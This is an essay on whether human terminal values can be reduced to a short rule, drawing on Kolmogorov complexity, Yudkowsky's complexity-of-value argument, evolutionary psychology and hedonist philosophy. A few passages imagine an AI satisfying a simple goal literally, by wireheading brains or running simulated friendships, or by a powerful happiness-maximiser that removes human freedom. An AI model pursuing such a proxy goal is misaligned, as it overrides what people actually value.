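# Incompressibility of value: whether terminal values can be shortened to a simple rule or derived from reasoning about means

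## What it means for values to have a short description

People seem to want many things for their own sake. The incompressibility thesis holds that no short principle or instruction generates these wants or reliably yields what people favour. A related claim is that an agent reasoning only about means would not arrive at human ends. The subject draws on ethics, where philosophers since Plato have argued over whether there is one ultimate good or several, and on the mathematics of description length, which defines "short" exactly.

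Something has terminal value to a person who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value to a person who wants it because it leads to something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, illustrates the difference in his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone who wants chocolate pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket, then takes them back out when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The keys and the drive had instrumental value, so the shopper stopped wanting them once they no longer led to chocolate. The chocolate, or the pleasure of eating it, had terminal value. Philosophers more often say "intrinsic" or "final" value, though they do not always treat those two words as synonyms. Nearly everyone takes intrinsic values to be final values, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe, but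 whether all final values are intrinsic is open to dispute.

According to a traditional argument, every chain of explanations for why something is good must end somewhere. Helping people in need may be good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs may be good because it pleases them. If each thing derives its goodness from the next, the chain must eventually reach something that "just is" good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). This gives a reason to believe in at least one terminal value, but leaves open how many there are.

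Yudkowsky also puts the distinction in a form exact enough to locate each kind of value. A decision-maker has a set of possible actions, a set of possible outcomes, a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each outcome, and beliefs about how probable each outcome is after each action. The expected utility of an action $A$ is then

$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} u(O)\,P(O \mid A),$$

and the decision-maker picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a man's sister has pneumonia. He assigns 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Those are also the expected utilities of the two actions, so he gives her the penicillin. Should he come to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, and $u$ would not have changed at all. Terminal values belong to $u$; instrumental values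 depend on beliefs about what leads to what. For an agent built this way, asking whether terminal values have a short description is asking how briefly someone could write down $u$.

Yudkowsky concedes that people cannot list all their values and how they connect, and may need a moment to notice that they want to reduce crime for the sake of human lives and happiness. Any list of human terminal values is therefore partly guesswork.

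Writers on this subject most often cite the list of values in *Ethics* (1973), by the American philosopher William Frankena. Its eighteen entries include life and consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, peace and security, truth, knowledge and wisdom, beauty, and aesthetic experience. Frankena also lists virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods and evils, harmony in one's own life, power and achievement, self-expression, freedom, adventure and novelty, and a good reputation.

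In *Complexity of value*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky presents the items on Frankena's list as things that many cultures and people seem to value. Frankena described them more narrowly, as "candidates" that philosophers had considered when they asked what is good apart from its consequences. He added that the items overlap and that others could be included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to one conspicuous omission, the value that some people find in wilderness or in animal species. The list is good evidence that thoughtful people have given many different answers, few of which look like restatements of the others. But it does not survey humanity as a whole, and it cannot show that nothing simpler underlies the entries.

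Frankena himself thought his list of eighteen entries could be reduced to something simpler. He concluded that only the experience of a listed thing is good in itself, such as contemplating beauty or knowing a truth. Leaving aside the entries about the overall pattern of a life, he held that these experiences are good because they contain satisfaction, some kind of excellence, or both. But he measured excellence "by some standard appropriate to" each activity, and the standards for gymnastics, history and moral conduct are very different. Whether his reduction counts as a short description depends on how long it would take to write those standards out, and counting words in English will not settle that.

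### Measuring the length of a description

Mathematicians have a measure that does not rely on counting words. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it and then halts:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,\ell(p) : M(p) = x\,\},$$

where $x$ is the object written as a string of binary digits, $M$ is a machine that runs programs in the chosen language, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a string of ten thousand 1s. A one-line program prints the string: repeat "print 1" ten thousand times. The number 10,000 takes fourteen binary digits to write, and the rest of the program is a fixed overhead. Now take ten thousand tosses of a fair coin, written as 1s and 0s. Short programs are far too few to cover all the sequences that the coin might produce,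 so almost certainly the best anyone can do is a program that contains the whole string and prints it. A string like that is incompressible: it has no description much shorter than itself.

The digits of π look as patternless as coin tosses, yet a short program can generate as many of them as anyone likes. A list of values as miscellaneous as Frankena's might likewise follow from a short rule.

Grünwald and Vitányi give the proof that no program can compute $K(x)$ for every string. A search can keep finding shorter programs for a given object, but in general the searcher cannot tell whether the latest one is close to the shortest. So although someone who believes that human values follow from a simple principle could in theory win the debate by producing the principle and showing that it works, an opponent has no comparable demonstration and must argue from probability and the record of failed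 attempts.

What about the choice of language? A program that is short in one may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage: for any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C.$$

The proof starts with the shortest Java program that prints $x$. Putting a LISP translator that runs Java programs in front of it gives a LISP program that prints $x$. This program is longer than the Java program by exactly the length of the translator. The same method works from LISP to Java. The translator's length depends on the two languages, not on $x$.

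That constant may be large, though according to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) it stops mattering once the strings are long enough. Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the theory's three founders, thought it harmless in practice. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes his view that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is defined "with what amounts to uniqueness". Human values are a harder case than a novel because nobody has a full text of them. They are also a single object, not a series of ever longer strings, and Grünwald and Vitányi caution that stating an exact complexity for one object means little. "Maximise happiness" is two words long for a reader who already knows what happiness is. In a language that lacks the concept, the translator would have to supply it, and the theorem allows the translator to be longer than the rest of the description.

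Conditional complexity, written $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given another object $y$. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the invariance theorem holds for this quantity too. A sequence of ten thousand coin tosses has high complexity on its own, but given a copy of the sequence, a short program that prints its input is enough. How long a description of human values must be therefore depends on what the reader already has, and the length may be very different for a reader who starts with nothing than for one who can consult living people.

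### Three claims about value

Yudkowsky's article applies this vocabulary to ethics. He was concerned with what a programmer would have to write into an AI system for it to act well, and he separates three claims that together imply that no simple hand-written goal would be enough.

Yudkowsky calls the first claim the intrinsic complexity of value, meaning that the properties people want the world to have consist of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. He illustrates it by imagining a teacher trying to explain worthwhile happiness to a machine. The machine first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human being in a perfect simulation. The teacher objects that friendships ought to be real, not hallucinated, and the machine asks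 what makes a friendship good. Each correction adds something that the earlier ones did not imply. Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example" that may still give an important intuition. The caution is fair, because the explanation may fail only because the teacher has not yet found the right principle.

Incompressibility is the claim that no simple principle captures what is valuable. Yudkowsky claims both that attempts to reduce human values to some very simple principle fail and that no simple instruction happens to bring about outcomes of high value. These claims are separable, since an instruction might produce good results without summarising anybody's values. His main reason for expecting failure in advance is a counting argument that few long strings have short programs.

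Fragility is the claim that a small error in the description loses most of what the values favour. Yudkowsky imagines an exact specification a thousand bytes long. An agent working from 950 of those bytes might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it, if the missing 50 contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result. Fragility affects whether a shorter, approximate description would be good enough, which Kolmogorov complexity does not address because it concerns exact reproduction.

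By contrast, Yudkowsky thinks that forming true beliefs does have a short core. Ideally, it comes down to preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human beings to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out general relativity. If values had a core like that, getting a few moral questions right would carry over to unfamiliar ones.

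None of the three claims covers indirect specification, which means describing values by pointing to the people who hold them instead of listing their content. Yudkowsky's slogan is that there is no simple and "non-meta" solution, and when a reader asked what "meta" meant, he explained that it covered anything that adds a level of indirection. A system that learns human values from labelled examples is meta in this sense, and so is one that models people's minds to work out what they want. An earlier wording of the article, preserved in LessWrong's revision history, limits the claim to goals that are "directly about what sort of world to create".

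Yudkowsky also rules out a very small program that might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. He excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would wrong the creatures it created. But Kolmogorov complexity depends only on a program's length, not on its running time or the harm it does. If such a program exists, the unqualified statement in LessWrong's wiki page *Complexity of value* that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity is false. The claim would then hold only for descriptions that people could find and would be willing to use.

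### Four candidates for compression

"Human values" can refer to at least four things, and people on both sides slide between them.

"Values" can mean the motives that people actually have, which psychology and evolutionary biology study. It can also mean the values people would endorse on reflection, perhaps in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state reached when principles and particular judgements have been adjusted until they fit one another. A third meaning is the moral truth, if there is one, which might differ from anything that people want or would come to want. A fourth is a goal whose pursuit would turn out well. This last meaning is the one that concerns engineers, and Yudkowsky's formal statement of his thesis uses it.

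Hedonism shows that a short moral truth does not guarantee a short goal. If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, the moral truth fits in a sentence. But Frankena recounts what philosophers call the hedonistic paradox: people who consciously take pleasure as their end tend to miss it, while those who pursue other things for their own sakes tend to find it. If that is right, "seek pleasure" is a poor goal for a human being even by the hedonist's own standard. A better goal would include caring about friends, work, music and many other things, and it would be much longer than the truth that justified it. The paradox is a generalisation about human psychology and need not hold for someone who is trying to please others, but one case is enough to show that the two lengths can differ.

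LessWrong's page grants that even if human drives are many and irreducible, the morally relevant ones might form a manageable subset. Any argument from what people want to what is good needs a premise connecting the two. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people ultimately desire. Critics from G. E. Moore onwards replied that the conclusion does not follow. Frankena points out that it does follow if Mill adds the premise that something is good as an end if and only if people desire it as an end, but that premise then needs its own defence.

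### Who holds which view

Yudkowsky is the main advocate of incompressibility. Its oldest rival is value monism, the view that there is one ultimate value. Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all held that this value is pleasure. Nietzsche, on Frankena's reading, held that it is power, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed, by Yudkowsky's account, that all human value comes down to improving the compression of sensory information. Most philosophers who have written on the question have not been hedonists, and many are value pluralists, who hold that there are several ultimate values, none reducible to another. Pluralism does not by itself make values incompressible, since the list of values can be short. The one W. D. Ross defended has only four entries (pleasure, knowledge, virtue, and happiness in proportion to desert). A monist's single value, meanwhile,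 could need such a long definition that a programmer would face the same difficulty Yudkowsky describes.

On a third view, ends can be derived from reasoning about means. One reader of Yudkowsky's article argued that any being which takes evolution seriously must put survival first, and must then value freedom, because surviving unforeseen dangers requires exploration. The American pragmatist John Dewey attacked the distinction between means and ends, arguing that most of what people do is good or bad both in itself and in its results. Frankena agreed with this observation but denied that it abolishes the distinction.

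There is also a case for suspending judgement, since Yudkowsky admits that nobody can establish his thesis definitively without first settling what moral claims are about. Another reader doubted that the degree of complexity matters much, because even if everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one written definition of that goal. The reply was that it matters a great deal whether there are simple and robust ways to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones. If there are, a system limited to modest tasks could avoid the catastrophes while people were still undecided about the best long-term future.

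## The case that value cannot be shortened

Yudkowsky's counting argument on Arbital is that most long strings have no short program that outputs them, so a specification of human values probably has none either. The premise about strings is a theorem, but extending it to values requires an assumption about where values come from, and most of the dispute is over that assumption.

### Counting strings and programs

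A byte is eight binary digits, so a string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 digits, and there are $2^{8000}$ such strings. Programs are strings of binary digits too. A program of at most 990 bytes has at most 7,920 digits, and the number of strings up to that length is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{7920} = 2^{7921} - 1.$$

Each program prints at most one string before it halts. Even if every one of these programs printed a different string of 1,000 bytes, the share of such strings with a program that short would be less than

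$$\frac{2^{7921}}{2^{8000}} = 2^{-79},$$

or about one in 600,000 billion billion. More generally, fewer than one string in $2^{c-1}$ has a program at least $c$ digits shorter than itself. The length of the strings makes no difference to this, and neither does the programming language. A different language changes which strings have short programs, but the same ceiling applies to how many do.

According to Arbital, fewer than 1 in 1024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. This is true but far too weak, because 1024 is $2^{10}$, which is roughly the bound for saving ten bits, and ten bytes are eighty bits. Compression to 10 bytes, which Yudkowsky also mentions, is rarer still. There are fewer than $2^{81}$ programs of that size, so the share of strings they could print is below $2^{-7919}$, a decimal with more than 2,300 zeros after the point.

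These shares are probabilities only if every string is equally likely. The bound holds for any decoding method, including ordinary file-compression software, yet such software routinely shortens a page of English by far more than ten bytes. Going by the count alone, the odds against that would be 600,000 billion billion to one. The count is correct, but the letters in English text are not chosen at random. A specification of human values in English or computer code would presumably shrink by ten bytes too, so the thesis cannot depend on that figure. It requires the much weaker claim that nothing as short as a sentence or a few lines of code would be enough.

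Yudkowsky's claim that true belief has a short core raises a further difficulty. A list of all the rules that people follow in finding fruit, avoiding snakes and predicting the motions of the planets would look as long and miscellaneous as Frankena's list of goods and, by the counting argument, would be just as unlikely to have a shorter form. If Yudkowsky is right that something short lies behind these rules, the number of items cannot be what separates values from beliefs.

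The count also gives less support than it seems to for his other claim, that no simple instruction happens to bring about good outcomes. Many different goals might be good enough. Suppose that one possible goal in a billion is acceptable, and that acceptable goals are as common among short programs as among long ones. Then about two million billion of the programs of up to ten bytes would state an acceptable goal. If the share were one in $2^{200}$, probably no ten-byte program would state one, but an enormous number of hundred-byte programs would. The support therefore depends on how small the share of acceptable goals is, which is what the claim of fragility is about.

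### What a proof could establish

Could a defender leave probability aside and prove that a particular specification has no short program? If its complexity is high enough, no. In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, another founder of the theory of description length, showed that a formal theory cannot prove high complexity for specific strings beyond a fixed bound. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference from which a computer could, given unlimited time, print every theorem. For each such theory that proves only truths there is a number $L$, and the theory proves no statement of the form

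$$K(x) > L$$

for any particular string $x$.

To see why, suppose that a theory did prove such statements for arbitrarily large numbers. A program could then generate the theorems one after another until it reached one of the form $K(x) > N$, output that $x$ and halt. The program consists of a fixed part, which contains the axioms and the search routine, and the number $N$, which takes only about $\log_2 N$ binary digits to write. If the fixed part has 5,000 digits and $N$ is 10,000, the whole program has about 5,014 digits. Yet it outputs a string that, according to the theorem, no program of 10,000 digits or fewer can output. The theorem is therefore false, which contradicts the assumption that the theory proves only truths. So the bound $L$ cannot be much larger than the length of the fixed part. A theory with more axioms may have a higher bound, but it still has one.

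Mathematicians can prove by the counting argument that nearly all strings of a million digits have a complexity close to a million. Oddly, a theory with a bound of about 5,000 cannot prove this of any particular string.

One working short description would refute the incompressibility thesis, but no proof about a specific string could establish its strong form, because the string's complexity would lie above Chaitin's limit. A weaker claim might fall below the limit, for instance that no program of ten bytes or fewer prints a given specification. Someone could in principle prove that by eliminating the short programs one at a time, though there are about $2^{81}$ of them, some never halt, and nobody has the full specification to compare with their output. Chaitin's limit is not evidence for the thesis either, since it would apply equally if a short description existed and nobody had found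 it.

### Is simplicity the rare case?

In 2011 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why anyone should think human values are complex, given that people might discard much of what they now seem to want after enough reflection. One defender of the thesis replied that the burden of proof lay with those who think values are simple. Of all the values an agent could have, very few can be stated briefly without pointing to particular things in the world. Humans would have one of those few only if their minds had a clean design, with an explicit goal that governed everything else, and as far as anyone can tell they don't. The defender compared believing in simple values to expecting all the air in a room to gather in one corner on a regular grid, when expecting it to be spread out takes no special evidence.

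This is better than the bare counting argument because it appeals to what people know about minds, but it still relies heavily on the example. Another participant asked why simplicity should count as rare, since much of mathematics deals with things that tend to be simple, and said somebody has to show that minds are not among them. The atoms in a grain of salt sit on a regular grid, although counting the possible arrangements would make that look as unlikely as all the air gathering in the corner. Physicists expect a grid in one case and disorder in the other because they know how each arrangement comes about. Expectations about values should likewise depend on the process that produced those values.

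Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts, gives little support to the view that values are simple. It applies to the explanation of how people came by their values, and a simple process can produce a complicated result. For example, air molecules follow a few laws, but a full list of their positions at a given moment would be immensely long.

A brain holds a great deal of information, and not all of it concerns what its owner wants. Some people with Tourette's syndrome utter curses they do not mean, and some people become addicted to gambling more easily than others. Few of them would want a description of their values to include these facts. The defender answered that something in the brain must be relevant, since people make decisions there, and that nobody should assume without evidence that the relevant part is simple. That seems right, but it is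 far from showing that the relevant part is long.

A contributor to *Rationality Reading Group*, an online discussion from 2016, granted that things that look complex sometimes have surprisingly simple explanations. But human values took millions of years to form, the contributor argued, and the "arbitrary contingencies" of that history make any really simple model of them unlikely to be accurate. Many clever people have also looked for such a model without success. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) likens this search to a merry-go-round on which each new moral theory meets its own counterexamples. Another participant in the discussion thought it more useful to find the error in each simple proposal than to reject them all in advance, because the errors teach people something about what they value. Both views are sensible, and someone who expects every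 simple proposal to fail can still learn from how each one fails.

### One criterion, many drives

Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that natural selection, which produced the human brain, could be expected to leave it with a jumble of separate desires. Selection has a single criterion, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. A gene spreads when it causes more copies of itself to survive into later generations than its rivals do, whether through its carrier's offspring or through those of relatives who also carry it. A sister counts for half, because she has a 50 per cent chance of sharing any given variation in a person's genes. Survival counts only so far as it helps with reproduction, so steel skin would be no improvement if it reduced an animal's reproductive capacity by 1 per cent.

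An engineer working to that criterion might build creatures that wanted fitness and nothing else. They would have sex only to conceive, and they would give up sweets as soon as eating them began to harm their prospects. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren until illness made them a net drain on the family, and would then kill themselves. People sometimes object that such creatures would starve without a separate drive to eat. Yudkowsky replies that a creature will eat if it wants descendants and knows that it must eat to have them. He says it will also look into things for no particular reason if it knows that doing so tends to be useful.

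Human beings do not work like that, as sex with contraception shows. Among human ancestors, sex led to births often enough that genes making it enjoyable spread. Those genes attached pleasure to sex itself, so people can enjoy it even when conception is impossible. If people wanted sex only as a means to having descendants, a couple would lose interest once they put on a condom, just as Yudkowsky's shopper loses interest in the car keys when there is no chocolate left to buy. But couples who understand how condoms work still want sex, so by the test that separates terminal from instrumental values, sex is not merely a means to reproduction for them.

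The taste for sugar is linked to reproduction by a longer chain of causes. An animal that eats sugary food in the autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in the spring and has young in the summer. No animal before human beings could have worked that out. Selection favoured brains to which an apple tastes good, so each animal had only to learn how to get more apples. The reward was closely tied to the animal's behaviour but only distantly to its reproductive success. In a modern sweet shop, the link to reproductive success no longer holds. A customer who has plenty to eat and knows that more sugar will do harm may decide not to buy anything, but that knowledge doesn't make the sweets taste any less good.

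Yudkowsky gives two reasons why selection never replaced all these rewards with a desire for fitness, even once there were brains that could reason. The first is that nobody knew enough to act on such a desire. The idea of natural selection is less than two hundred years old, and biologists have only recently come to understand many of the causes of reproductive success, including reciprocal altruism, in which animals help others that are likely to return the help. Without that knowledge, an agent trying to maximise its fitness would do badly. The second reason is that selection works by small changes and cannot redesign a brain from scratch. When the ancestors of modern humans began to reason about all sorts of things, it took a relatively small change for them to reason about how to get what they already found rewarding, which included food, sex, building nests, driving off competitors,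 helping siblings, forming alliances, discovering important truths and winning arguments.

This is a very strong argument that reproductive success is not what people ultimately want, but a weaker argument that their actual wants have no short description. Yudkowsky writes of "a thousand shards of desire", but the number is a figure of speech. A dozen independent drives would fit the same evolutionary history, and describing them might take only a page. A hedonist could also accept every step of the argument and conclude that selection gave people one terminal value, pleasure, with many different triggers. The argument also doesn't apply to every possible mind. Yudkowsky agrees that creatures devoted purely to fitness are possible in principle, and he thinks another billion years of natural selection might even produce them.

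### Drives that make up for ignorance

If selection works as Yudkowsky describes, animals should have some drives that do not derive from hunger or other obvious bodily needs. In the psychologist Clark Hull's influential theory, by contrast, an animal seeks something only because it meets a need such as food, water, sex or the avoidance of pain, or because the animal has learned to associate it with meeting one. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews the findings that led most psychologists to reject this account of curiosity. Under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross electrified grids to reach one. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window, and work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no reward.

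Evolution appears to have made curiosity a drive in its own right, even though it presumably did so because curiosity helped animals find food and escape danger. Hull's followers could have said that the animals described above had learned to associate exploring with food. But a learned attraction would fade if exploring stopped leading to food, and the attraction of exploring does not fade. Children also begin to explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it is useful.

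Singh and colleagues then used two computer simulations to study how such drives could arise. Their agents used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually learns to behave in ways that increase its total. The researchers separated this reward from fitness, which was their own measure of how well the agent had done. In both experiments an agent's fitness was the number of times it ate. They searched for the reward function $r$ that led to the highest average fitness,

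$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\ \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)],$$

where $R$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, $h$ is everything that happens in an agent's lifetime, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime. The average runs over a range of environments. One option in $R$ was simply to reward the agent for eating. The best reward function could therefore never do worse than that one, by definition. The open questions were whether it would do better, by how much, and what else it would reward.

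In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contained food. Once the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat the food before it escaped, and an open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions in lifetimes of 10,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 environments. In a second version, each lifetime was 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

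The best reward function outperformed the best one based on eating alone in both versions. When there was food throughout, it gave a hungry agent a positive reward for having a box half open, though opening a box does nothing for fitness by itself. When the food came late, it penalized the same situation by 0.01 and most other hungry states by 0.05, so opening boxes was still the better option. Agents with this reward spent the half of their lives without food running between the boxes and opening them, and were ready when food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stood beside one box and waited for it to close. Some reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but their agents did worse because they did not stop to eat.

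The second experiment produced a much larger gap. The agent, drawn as a bird, searched for a worm at the end of one of three short corridors. It could see the worm only on reaching it, and after each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The agent planned its moves using a model of the world that it learned from experience, but the model relied only on what the agent could currently see, which was not enough. The agent could receive reward for having just eaten and for doing something it had not done recently in the same position. Averages over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps were as follows.

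| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

An agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its lifetime. It got stuck because it kept expecting food where it had found food before. An agent that moved at random did far better, and one rewarded mostly for novelty did better still, more than 370 times as well as the agent rewarded only for eating.

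The size of these gaps partly depends on the experiments' design. The researchers chose the rate at which boxes closed so that moving between them would be worthwhile, and they offered novelty as a possible reward because they expected exploration to help. The experiments show that an agent can do better by the designer's measure when it pursues something else, but they don't show how often this happens in nature.

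The advantage also depended on the agents' limitations. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple reward for eating would have produced the best possible behaviour in a stable environment, given unlimited time and a suitable learning method. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who similarly conclude that, for a person who fully understood how the world works, the goal of having as many descendants as possible would do strictly better than one that also valued eating and sex. For anyone else, there is an evolutionary reason for the intermediate steps to be desirable in themselves. This is close to Yudkowsky's explanation, and it links the number of drives to what an animal does not know and cannot work out.

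In these experiments, selection for one thing produces a desire for another, but the results are much less informative about how long a description of desires must be. A short list is enough in these experiments. The best reward in the worm experiment, for example, consists of two numbers and a rule for measuring novelty. But the researchers allowed only two weights, so their search could not have found a long description even if one would have worked better.

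### The limit set by the genome

However many drives evolution built, the genome puts a ceiling on how much information it could have used to specify them. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two binary digits to record, so the whole sequence takes

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ binary digits},$$

or some 775 megabytes. Most human cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little.

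This is a conditional complexity, which assumes a reader who already has a living cell, a womb and the laws of chemistry, and can grow a person from the genome. Specifying the inherited part of human motivation then takes at most 775 megabytes, plus a short instruction to look for it in the resulting person. The true figure is almost certainly far lower, because much of the genome is repetitive and would compress well, and a large part of the rest is for building kidneys, bones and other organs. The arithmetic sets no minimum, so it doesn't rule out an inherited core of a few lines. But the maximum is also 775,000 times the length of Yudkowsky's imaginary thousand-byte specification, which leaves plenty of room for values that nobody could write out by hand. It excludes only an unlimited store of separate wants given to people by evolution.

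The ceiling also does not apply to everything that people come to value. Yudkowsky's example of a modern pleasure is Bach on a CD. Genes may help explain why someone enjoys music, but no gene contains the works of Bach. The same is true of love for a particular child, loyalty to a particular country or devotion to a religion, which depend on language, upbringing, other people and accidents that are not recorded in any genome. Identical twins have nearly identical DNA but grow up to care about different things. A full description of an adult's values would have to include whatever these influences added, unless the reader already had that information, and nobody has worked out a comparable ceiling for that part.

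## The case that one value underlies the rest

A value monist can accept that genes, upbringing and accident explain why one person is devoted to Bach and another to a religion. If hedonism is the correct form of monism, Bach and religion are two of the many things that please people, and only the pleasure is good in itself. Most of a long list of human wants would then describe what pleases different people, and a statement of terminal values could leave that part out.

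### Pleasure as the single good

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, began his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by claiming that pain and pleasure determine both what people do and what they ought to do. He proposed comparing two actions by estimating, for each pleasure or pain they would cause, how intense it will be, how long it will last, how probable it is and how soon it will arrive. The next steps are to allow for any further pleasures and pains that will follow from it, repeat the exercise for everyone affected, and add up the results. Friendship, knowledge and freedom count only as causes of pleasure or protections against pain, so Frankena's eighteen entries reduce to one.

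Since Bentham, utilitarians had mostly used the principle of utility to attack accepted moral opinions. In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Henry Sidgwick tried to show that people who reject the principle already rely on it. He first appealed to intuition. He thought that people who reflect calmly on why knowledge or beauty matters can justify its importance only by its contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. He knew that several cultivated people disagreed, so he also argued that, in their ordinary judgements, people praise other goods roughly in proportion to the pleasure those goods produce.

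Sidgwick found knowledge a harder case than beauty, but he noted that people respect it most when it turns out to be useful. They tolerate apparently useless research partly because such research has often proved useful later, and they tend to complain of wasted effort when a line of inquiry seems unlikely ever to do so. In the public quarrel over vivisection (operating on live animals for research), both sides generally argued on utilitarian grounds. Sidgwick found something similar with virtue. Nearly everyone wants more of it, but a few people have cultivated it to the point of fanaticism and neglected other conditions of happiness. He expected his readers to agree that the effect on general happiness should settle how far to cultivate it.

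Sidgwick thought that the same principle accounts for the moral rules people follow and their accepted exceptions, and that people naturally appeal to it when two rules conflict. It also helps explain why the rules vary. Sidgwick points out that people expect more courage of a soldier than of a priest, and less candour of a diplomat than of most others. He also cites the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart, who said that South Sea Islanders needed little labour to live and regarded theft as a minor offence, while societies with little commerce condemned lending at interest because their moneylenders usually profited from other people's hardship.

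This amounts to a claim about compression, that someone who knew what makes people happy and how actions turn out could reconstruct most of common morality from one principle. Anything the principle got wrong would have to be listed as an exception, and a longer list would mean less compression. Sidgwick admits there are exceptions, but he explains many as exaggerations of a useful feeling or as survivals from a time when the feeling was useful.

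Sidgwick also denies that people usually arrived at their moral rules by calculating consequences. The further back he looked, the less clearly people seemed to connect morality with happiness. This leaves open why moral rules tend to promote happiness. Sidgwick reports that Adam Smith agreed that people approve of useful and agreeable qualities but denied that usefulness is the main source of their approval. Natural selection gives a reason to take Smith seriously. People's taste for sugar once led them to foods that helped them have descendants, but they didn't eat those foods for that purpose. Similarly, moral rules might closely match what promotes happiness even if people care about honesty and fairness for their own sake. To tell whether they do, we need cases where the honest or fair act would not produce the most happiness.

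### Looking for a better route

Yudkowsky's Arbital article uses such cases to test claims that people want A only for the sake of B. The test is to find a third alternative that produces more B without A. Anyone who wanted A only as a means would switch to it without regret. If people who understand the choice still want A, the claim is false.

A little more freedom can make a person a little happier, so an agent that cared only about human happiness, and could make only small changes, might well push for freedom. This seems to support the claim that people want freedom only because it makes them happier. But if the agent became far more powerful, it could produce a large number of brains and set them all to maximum happiness, with no reason to let any of them choose anything. Most people who value freedom would find something badly wrong with this outcome, which suggests that happiness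 is not all they want.

A milder example, without the science fiction, is a town whose residents choose their own work, friends and opinions, and whose average happiness is 7 out of 10. A benevolent manager offers to make all these choices for them and guarantees an average of 9. If the residents want freedom only as a means to happiness, they should accept at once and miss their freedom no more than Yudkowsky's shopper misses the drive to the supermarket. If some of them believe the guarantee and still hesitate, they seem to want freedom for its own sake.

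Sidgwick considered a similar case and expected the opposite result. He thought it paradoxical that people would still consider any degree of freedom desirable if they were certain it did nothing for the general happiness. His wording makes it easy to agree, because a reader imagining freedom that makes nobody happier may well picture free people who are miserable. If the manager of the town offered exactly 7, the residents would be as happy without freedom as with it. Sidgwick would have to predict that they would not care which they had, and that seems doubtful.

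Monists can reply that the residents' attachment to freedom is a habit or a mistake. In most people's experience, losing freedom goes with humiliation and pain, and the aversion may persist even when somebody assures them that no pain will follow. Mill explained the miser's love of money similarly. The residents may also say they believe the guarantee while privately doubting it, since rulers who promise happiness in exchange for obedience have a poor record. Sidgwick accepted the hedonistic paradox, that people who aim only at pleasure tend to miss it, so a hedonist should expect happy people to be attached to freedom for its own sake.

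This is a good defence of hedonism as an account of what is good, but it requires giving up hedonism as an account of what people want. Calling a desire a habit explains where it came from but doesn't make it a means to something else. If the residents would keep their freedom after fully understanding the offer, then freedom is one of their terminal values by the ordinary definition.

The test can show that A is not merely a means to B, but A might still be a means to something else. Frankena's list has eighteen entries, so there are $18 \times 17 = 306$ claims of the form "people want this one only for the sake of that one". Even if all 306 are false, every entry might still serve some value missing from the list.

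### Comparing whole worlds

The philosopher G. E. Moore, who criticised Mill's argument for hedonism, applied a similar method to entire worlds. He asked which things would be good if nothing else existed. If only pleasure passed this test, a world containing only pleasure would be better than one with slightly less pleasure that also contained knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities. Moore found this absurd, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the chapter "The Ideal" of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he judged that by far the most valuable things are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects.

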